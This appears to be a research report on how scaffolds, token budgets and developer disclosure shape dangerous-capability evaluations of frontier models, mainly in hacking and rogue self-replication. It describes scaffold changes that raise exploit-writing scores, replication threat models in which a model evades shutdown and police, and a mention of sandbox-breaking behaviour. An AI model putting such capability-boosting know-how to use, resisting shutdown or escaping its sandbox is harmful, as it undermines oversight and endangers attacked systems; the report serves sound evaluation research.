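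The wording of OpenAI's latest hacking assessment takes elicitation into account. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert views. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating in September. A Critical rating means that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what Astra can do under good conditions, so it isn't comparable with a replication score from a basic scaffold.

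Outside testers may not be able to reproduce those conditions. Before the launch, OpenAI planned to initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, so someone with ordinary access would again be measuring the safeguards as well as the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and put self-replication on a secondary list of risks that needed more research. Hacking stayed on the main list. The domains OpenAI tracks most closely have thresholds and safeguards, which give the company a strong reason to test those domains well.

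Even within hacking, scores from two developers are hard to compare. ExploitGym is a set of 869 real flaws for which the model must write a working exploit. OpenAI's Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869, or about 39%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on that model's system card. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published separate results for time limits of two and six hours, and had the model judge whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. A longer time limit or a more lenient judge could plausibly account for Astra's three-point lead.

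Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original tests. The error didn't involve dangerous capabilities, but a similar one in the tests for a single dangerous domain would look just like a difference in skill between domains.

Comparisons between one company's models can be cleaner. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic disabled Opus's safeguards for the comparison, so refusals by those safeguards can't explain the gap. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws, but it doesn't show how either model's hacking ability compares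 with its ability to persuade.

Mowshowitz raises a problem about both biology and hacking that better disclosure of test conditions would not solve. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher hacking tier, in which a model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new attack methods. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed the company's mind. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the model was close to that tier, or whether another month of work on the scaffold would have gotten it there.

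### How far METR relies on developers

An outside team could equalise effort across domains by applying the same standards to all of them, but independent testers get much of their information about elicitation from the developer.

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually open about how it tested each domain. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could soon automate AI research, or acquire resources and survive without human help, which it calls rogue replication. It did not assess persuasion. It based its judgement about replication on the model's time horizon across 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, rather than on replication tasks. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. An aggressive projection of the trend gave about 13 hours by April 2026. METR considered that too low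 for rogue replication, which would require a model to run complex operations reliably while fraud teams and the police tried to stop it.

The inference works only if replication isn't much easier for a model than software work of similar length. Strong separability would cast doubt on that assumption, since a model could be either better or worse at replication than at software work. METR argues that models usually do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks, and cites agents that could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This is a good reason to think that any error in the estimate overstates replication ability. But because METR inferred its low rating for replication from software performance, the rating is not a separate measurement that could be compared with a software score to show an uneven profile.

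METR made serious efforts to check its elicitation. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's. These checks could not reveal a technique that only OpenAI knew about, so METR sent the company a list of questions.

OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. It also stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to "drastically improve performance". METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. Even if they were, OpenAI could have withheld several techniques that each improved performance moderately rather than drastically, and those gains could add up.

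The schedule was also tight. METR got access to an early version of the model on November 4 and to the final one on November 7. OpenAI answered METR's most critical questions on November 10. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published version. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result of this review, and it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

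Newer METR assessments rely even more on developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days of access, half of what the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. METR based its findings, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card, mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself, all related to AI research.

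There is a decent case for relying on Anthropic's scores. Anthropic has worked with the model longer than any outsider, and METR could not have run 212 benchmarks in two weeks. Anthropic's scores may well be better elicited than any METR could produce alone. METR also used another source, which it couldn't disclose, to gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. But if Anthropic tested one domain badly, METR's conclusions would probably contain the same mistake.

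METR's own tests found that Mythos 5.1 performed unevenly across AI research tasks. The model was particularly impressive at a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress as it went. It remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR thinks this reflects a real weakness in judgement, and the Anthropic researcher it interviewed had a similar impression. But METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for tasks like the speed contest. If so, that training explains part of the gap, and similar training in open-ended research might narrow it.

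Mowshowitz reports that for Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He describes some of METR's evidence as close to anecdote, and several of the findings he quotes are Anthropic's reports of its own internal results. METR judged that the early version was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, and that should hold for the weaker released model too. But a high score from the early version would not show that the released model could score as high.

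## The same tasks retested with different agents

To measure how much a score depends on the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold, researchers can keep the tasks the same and change the agent. In some retests, scores have gone from near-failure to near-perfect. In others, elaborate commercial scaffolds have done no better than a simple loop. To judge an uneven profile, we need to know which of these results we would get by retesting a poorly tested domain.

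### Post-training and scaffolding

In March 2024, METR published a study of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, tested on 195 tasks. Those models are now far behind current ones, but the study separates the effect of OpenAI's post-training from the further effect of METR's own elicitation.

METR began with the base version of GPT-4, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. It completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. That is an increase of 2.1 in log-odds, the same as in the earlier worked example.

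METR then kept the June 2023 model and made the scaffold more complex in stages. The basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run Python code and command-line instructions. The "chat" scaffold switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. "All tools" added structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing, vision and better prompts. In the most complex version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

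All this work raised the score from 30% to 38%, a shift of about 0.4 in log-odds. The gain was not statistically significant, since each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has trained the model well for this kind of task.

METR gave reasons why the differences it measured could be too large or too small. It had included some groups of tasks only after seeing another agent succeed at some of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so post-training may have helped less than the results suggest. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations.

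The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for measuring dangerous capabilities. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score. Hacking made up 2%, from two exercises rated "Very Easy". The closest tasks to self-replication were four in which the agent had to keep a process working while another program tried to shut it down.

METR thought dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, which would leave more room for easy gains. If so, a model with heavy post-training in coding might have little left to elicit in coding but a lot in replication.

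METR also tried two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and the software library LangChain's version of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. Both agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a tester who picks a popular scaffold without checking it can easily lower a score by accident.

### Tests that held the model back

Two retests of hacking benchmarks in 2024 produced much larger gains. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with an earlier result of 29%.

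The 29% and 95% scores differ in model, task set and number of attempts, as well as scaffold. The 29% came from Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0, which solved 24 of 81 tasks. The 95% came from OpenAI models that solved 81 of 85 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. GPT-4o took the actions, and the stronger o1-preview wrote the plans.

A cleaner comparison stays with GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks:

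| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 26 |
| Original agent | 10 | 43 |
| Improved agent, with GPT-4o also planning | 5 | 79 |
| Improved agent, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |

The rise from 26 to 79 is still very large, a shift of 3.4 in log-odds. Extra attempts explain some of it, but the improved agent solved 36 more tasks than the original agent did with twice as many attempts.

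The original agent could take only ten actions. It saw only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues made changes that require little hacking expertise. They showed the model its full history, allowed up to 30 turns, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and had it reason before each action and write a plan.

They also removed features from the best agent one at a time. The agent solved 8 fewer tasks without OpenAI's structured output format, which helped the model write valid commands and submit flags correctly. It solved 4 fewer when limited to ten turns, and 3 fewer without planning, without the extra software, or with a ten-second limit on commands.

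Those losses add up to 21 tasks, but the best agent solved 55 more tasks than the original single-attempt agent. One reason for the difference is that every removal test kept the step-by-step reasoning, the full history and the extra attempts. Near the top of a benchmark, one feature can also make up for the lack of another. The removal tests are therefore a poor measure of how much each feature would have helped the original agent.

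With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the acting model, the agent solved 71 tasks, 10 fewer than with GPT-4o. On these tasks, a good agent built on a small model (with o1-preview still planning) easily beat a bad agent built on a larger one. Surprisingly, with the original agent, the older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 26.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo submitted flags belonging to other tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they thought might just mean the tasks were easy.

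They concluded that the training data probably contained part of the benchmark, but that the gains from better agents were real. That seems right. GPT-4o had the same training data in every row of the table, so memory alone can't explain the rise, although more turns and attempts give a model more chances to recall an answer. Even if all nine tasks were among the 79 solved, removing them leaves 70 solved out of 76.

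Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, retested part of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Meta had found that no model did very well and that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. But its test gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break the program. The model had no tools and was not allowed to write out any reasoning.

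Glazunov and Brand built an agent called Naptime, with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. It could take up to 16 steps per attempt. They ran both methods with one attempt and with twenty, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the agent from that of the extra attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and test | Original method, 1 attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
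|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, memory corruption | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

In the buffer-overflow tests, the model has to make a program write past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.02 with the original method to 0.71 with a different agent, so the agent accounted for most of the higher score. Twenty attempts with the original method reached only 0.20, and all of those successes were partial solutions worth half marks.

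Naptime helped much less on the memory-corruption tests, which required the model to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.06 on a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with Naptime unless it had several tries. The benefit differed even though both sets of tasks involve memory errors in C++ programs, so there is little reason to expect one scaffold to help equally in hacking and replication.

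The memory-corruption rows show corrected results. The headline result was originally a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that some programs had an unintended and very easy way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55. They had also added AddressSanitizer, software that makes memory errors easier to detect. Before the correction, this addition alone had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score with the original method, from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the headline gain therefore came from changes to the test or flaws in it.

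Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tests, because smaller models struggled to use so many tools. They also seemed to need clearer instructions. The original prompt did not tell the model to look for a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that did, the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 with twenty attempts.

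Glazunov and Brand cautioned that Naptime was still far from doing a security researcher's job, since much of that job is working out where to look. Within a few months, its successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The discovery suggests that Meta's low scores were a poor guide to what people would soon do with language models, though Big Sleep was a more developed system than Naptime, so the models in the original benchmark might not have found the flaw.

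### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Turtayev and colleagues spent several weeks improving their agent by looking at its failures on the benchmark, then reported its score on the same benchmark. Some of their changes, such as installing a tool for a common type of cryptography puzzle, may have helped more on those tasks than they would in hacking generally.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in a later study of InterCode, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They removed ten unsolvable tasks and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing, balanced by difficulty. They used one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and let it improve its agent without help from people or stronger models. With only eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, performance on the test tasks rose by more than 40% relative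 to the baseline, so a score of 50%, for example, would become more than 70%.

Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent: letting it make more attempts, take more steps per attempt, rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its own successful solutions, or redesign its workflow. The agent did the last two on the development tasks, so the split protects them from overfitting to the test tasks. Extra attempts and prompt rewriting still rely on feedback from the test task. An attacker could get such feedback from a local copy of a program, but not from a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses.

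UK AISI's main scaffold experiment leaves some doubt on this point. Its researchers spent two weeks improving the agent around a leading model by changing its command-line tool, adding known attack patterns to its prompt and redesigning it for longer tasks. The improved agent scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on UK AISI's hacking tasks than the institute's previous best scaffold.

UK AISI's trends report doesn't make clear whether the team tuned and scored the agent on the same tasks. The main text reports the gain on the "development set", which usually means the tasks used for tuning, but according to the chart caption, the team tuned the agent on "a separate development task set". If the tuning tasks were separate, the gain is decent evidence of what the agent could do on new tasks. Otherwise, it could be inflated by data leakage, which UK AISI's own elicitation protocol warns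 against.

The new scaffold also reached 25% success with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed. Giving two domains the same token budget therefore doesn't make elicitation equal if only one of them has a tuned scaffold.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

A gain of 10 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 0.7 on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 20% to 30%, and a model trained with five times as much compute would score 30% without it, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

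Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and generating better training data. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training run. UK AISI probably got its estimate that elicitation is equivalent to using five to twenty times as much training compute from this survey.

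The estimate is often a useful reminder that elicitation matters, but testers can't use it as a general correction to scores. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. Researchers are more likely to publish techniques that worked, usually on benchmarks that suit them, and a technique that helps with mathematics may do nothing for hacking. The survey also dates from 2023, when developers had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering.

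Compute-equivalent gain converts points, flags and time horizons into the same unit, but the result depends on how fast each score rises with training compute. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 20 points in hacking and 2 points in replication, and that these rates hold steady. A scaffold that adds 20 points in hacking is then worth a tenfold increase in compute. One that adds only 4 points in replication is worth a hundredfold increase, though it has barely changed what the model can do. To compare domains with this measure, testers would need a reliable scaling curve for each one.

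### Swapping one working scaffold for another

By 2026, researchers were mostly comparing scaffolds that already worked well. In February, METR tested whether it had been underestimating models by using its own scaffolds instead of commercial ones. It compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with ReAct, running both on Claude Opus 4.5. It also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, running both on GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them.

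METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to see how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

METR looked for reasons the commercial scaffolds might have been at a disadvantage. Claude Code seemed able to use more tokens, so METR repeated the test with four times the token budget, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also rescored some correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It thought OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

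The failed runs suggested that a scaffold that works well for its customers can be a poor choice for a test. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no user. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more if the user wanted it. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan to the end even after finding that its solution was poor.

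METR could easily have missed a moderate difference between the scaffolds, because time-horizon estimates are imprecise. It had also paired each model with the in-house scaffold that seemed to suit it better in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. A less careful pairing might have made the commercial scaffolds look better.

Vats and Golev (2026) found similarly small differences in success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of those differences were well within what chance could produce.

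OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that difference may come from how each program counts tokens, but it is too large to ignore. Under a tight token limit, OpenCode could have run out long before Goose and looked much less capable.

The gap between scaffolds also varied by kind of task, which the averages don't show. On writing new programs, the third scaffold, OpenHands-SDK, succeeded 69% of the time and the other two 38%. On security tasks, all three scored between 8% and 17%. With only eight programming tasks and six security tasks, this is only weak evidence, but it is the pattern we would expect if a scaffold helped in one domain and not in another.

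The best evidence on coding comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), where "harness" means scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. They also reran many of the same combinations unchanged, which earlier comparisons had rarely done.

When 45 hard tasks were rerun with nothing changed, the outcome typically differed on 13% of them. The figure was also 13% when the scaffold changed and 26% when the model changed. On a set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points.

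Liu and Han did find some larger effects, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two agents. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

OpenCode's deficit on the Qwen model probably came from how it handled replies that reached the maximum length. Claude Code told the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one of them failed. Raising the limit helped somewhat on the affected tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A tester could easily mistake this kind of failure for a lack of ability.

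### Why a general-assistant test found a 28-point difference

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tried three scaffolds on five models and reported that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

The figure comes from the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 84% on the harder questions with a team of planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong shrinks the gap to 14 points.

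The true difference could well be between 14 and 28 points, since both ways of handling the failed attempts have problems. Counting them as wrong is unfair to the two more structured scaffolds, the only ones the fault affected. Leaving them out may remove some of the harder attempts, because the fault occurred when the agent fetched web pages.

ReAct also differed from the other two scaffolds in its tools: it used a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of structure and tools. The other two scaffolds were the planner, actor and rater team and one that wrote a full plan before carrying it out. They had the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure.

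| Model, harder questions | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | 82% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75% | 86% | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 25% | 26 |

These scores again leave out the faulty attempts, and the differences are calculated from unrounded scores. For Opus, nearly all of the 28-point difference disappears once the tools are the same. For the other two models, a real difference remains. Planning everything in advance raised Gemini's score and greatly lowered Haiku's.

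Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The prediction failed on the harder questions, at least among Anthropic's models. But Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A model that can't reason before it acts may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the differences might be smaller under normal settings.

Liu and Han found limited evidence for this. With reasoning switched off, one model scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent but slightly higher in Claude Code and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that testers should be careful about applying Starace's numbers to models that reason.

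### What makes a scaffold matter

Most of the disagreement between these studies seems to come from how limited the original setup was. Meta's original test banned reasoning, and InterCode's first agent could barely see its own results. Fixing these basic problems produced very large gains. METR's ReAct and the simple mini-SWE-agent already let a model reason, run commands and respond to the results, and adding more structure usually helped little.

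UK AISI's SWE-bench results are also consistent with a change over time. UK AISI compared a basic ReAct agent with the best scaffolds outsiders had built for the benchmark. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and new models in a basic scaffold couldn't match the previous generation's best agents. By late 2025, the gap was closing. UK AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models.

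Something similar has happened in hacking research. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses), describes researchers replacing their complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. It also cites earlier work in which extra structure helped smaller models attack networks of several machines. A scaffold can help with planning that a model can't do by itself, and a stronger model needs less of that help.

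Faults in connecting a model to a test can also look like scaffold effects. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a coding benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models fine-tuned in one scaffold could lose up to 29 points when moved to another. Outside testers may see such losses more often as developers train models inside their own products.

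Web access can inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models could browse the web, and they fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. If they had given only one scaffold web access, it would have looked far better at programming than it was.

These results don't show that a competent general scaffold reaches a model's limit. The 2026 comparisons mostly swapped one general-purpose scaffold for another, and two such scaffolds can get the same score because both lack the same specialised tool. UK AISI spent two weeks on a scaffold for one specific domain, and it scored nearly 10 points higher than the institute's previous best.

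### What the retests leave untested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and hacking tasks. Researchers often reuse the same few hacking benchmarks, in part because they are public and scored automatically. The joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, for instance, reused InterCode and Cybench. Apart from METR's four tasks about keeping a process alive, these retests barely cover self-replication. None of them compares weak and strong scaffolds on a set of replication tasks such as RepliBench.

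This matters because the possible effect varies so widely. Scores of 5% and 50% differ by 2.9 in log-odds. The improvements to GPT-4o's agent on InterCode raised its score by 3.4 in log-odds, enough to close that gap. METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 raised its score by 0.4, which would take a 5% score to about 7%.

Changing the agent could affect replication scores a lot or very little, depending on which agent testers already use. If it can't see enough of its own results or runs out of turns while a file is still copying, fixing those problems might change the score a lot. If it already uses a competent general scaffold, switching to another general scaffold would probably change little, though a specialised one might still help. UK AISI doesn't disclose which scaffold it used for replication, so outsiders can't tell which case applies to its published scores.

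The retests suggest an easy check before treating a low replication score as evidence of low ability. Testers could run the same tasks in a second competent scaffold and rerun the first one unchanged. If the second scaffold does much better than the rerun, the original score was probably too low. If it doesn't, testers have ruled out the crudest elicitation failures, but the score could still be low because the agent lacks a specialised tool.

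Even this check would be hard to interpret with today's replication tests. Liu and Han calculate that one run per scaffold on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and UK AISI's published replication results cover just 11 tasks. Repeating each task many times would average out the luck in individual runs, but it would not show whether the same scaffold would help on other replication tasks.

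## Experiments that vary the token budget

The retests in the last section changed the agent. Another way to measure elicitation is to keep the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and vary only how many tokens the model may use. The most useful experiment of this kind, published by McFadyen and colleagues in June 2026, comes close to testing whether the same token limit affects different domains equally.

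### How the experiment worked

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They ran all six in the same simple ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro uses problems from real software projects, and FrontierMath covers advanced mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects. In HealthBench, medical answers are graded against criteria written by doctors.

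Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text of a run reached 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued from the summary, which let it work through more text than it can process at once. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a separate model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

Every model tried each task ten times, five times without feedback and five times with oracle feedback. In the no-feedback condition, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. Oracle feedback told the model whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and those runs stopped at the first fully correct answer.

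For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused results that UK AISI had collected. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models had tried The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, with up to 100 million. Models made five attempts at each, always with oracle feedback.

The main result for each benchmark is a cumulative success curve. For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The run counts as zero below that budget and as its best score above it:

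success at budget t = average over all runs of (best score if the model reached it within t tokens, otherwise 0)

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, this is just the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens. To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted anything below 1 point as a plateau.

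That threshold is low. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, so two successes in the second half of the token budget would make its curve count as still rising.

### What larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the upper end of the usual published range to the experiment's limit. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

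| Benchmark | Usual budget, upper end | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

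The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget barely changed. Each tenfold increase in budget raised TerminalBench scores almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger hardly raised scores.

The usual budget for TerminalBench is also smaller than the table suggests. The benchmark limits time rather than tokens, and the 7.3 million figure corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the shortest, 10 minutes, works out to a little under 1 million tokens. On most tasks, a published run therefore probably stops much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7 million.

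These starting points explain an apparent contradiction with UK AISI's summary of the same research programme. *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues started measuring at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of that gain had already happened.

The 25% also seems to be a relative increase, not 25 percentage points, because UK AISI reports an increase of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the gains in the table are no more than 12 points. Models ended up solving about two-thirds of the software tasks, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points, which is still a large gain to miss by stopping at 1 million tokens.

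The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is especially rough. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so each one accounts for more than 8 percentage points of the score.

Readers of other evaluations usually can't tell where a score falls on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on these benchmarks and the two hacking tests and found that 42 gave no token limit.

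### Ways the curves can flatter a model

Oracle feedback, which tells a model whether its answer is correct, may inflate the gains from a larger token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. A model that knows its answer is wrong can keep guessing, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't provide that feedback. Feedback also raised success on SWE-Bench Pro, though by less, and had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

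Oracle feedback is less of a worry for hacking, because attackers can usually see whether a break-in worked.

Even the no-feedback condition is scored generously, because a run earns credit if any of its answers was right, even one the model later replaced. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Rates fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

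Low-budget scores may be misleading when they are read off long runs. A METR note, *metrics of model ability* (2026), points out that people and models may work differently if they are told their budget. A model told it can use millions of tokens might explore for a while before answering and so score poorly at 64,000 tokens, but it might have answered sooner if told that 64,000 was the limit. The curves could therefore understate performance at small budgets and exaggerate the benefit of large ones. The note says the size of this effect is unclear.

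### Ways the curves can hold a model back

A plateau can also come from the test protocol. When models received no feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended every HealthBench run and between 92% and 98% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Very few of these runs used up their tokens. In this scaffold, models ran out of new HealthBench answers long before they reached 10 million tokens, so the flat curve doesn't show what they do with that much medical reasoning.

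McFadyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if they split each token budget between ten separate runs and counted a task as solved when any run solved it. Scores rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks.

Some of the HealthBench gain may come from random marking errors. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. Compared with stronger models, it scored answers more than 0.2 too high about 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low about 18% of the time, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average, but taking the best of ten runs favors runs that were marked too high.

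Separate runs may become more useful than one long run at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and scored them with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets each gained less from a longer run than it would have from independent attempts. A tester who sees one long run level off should therefore try restarting before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

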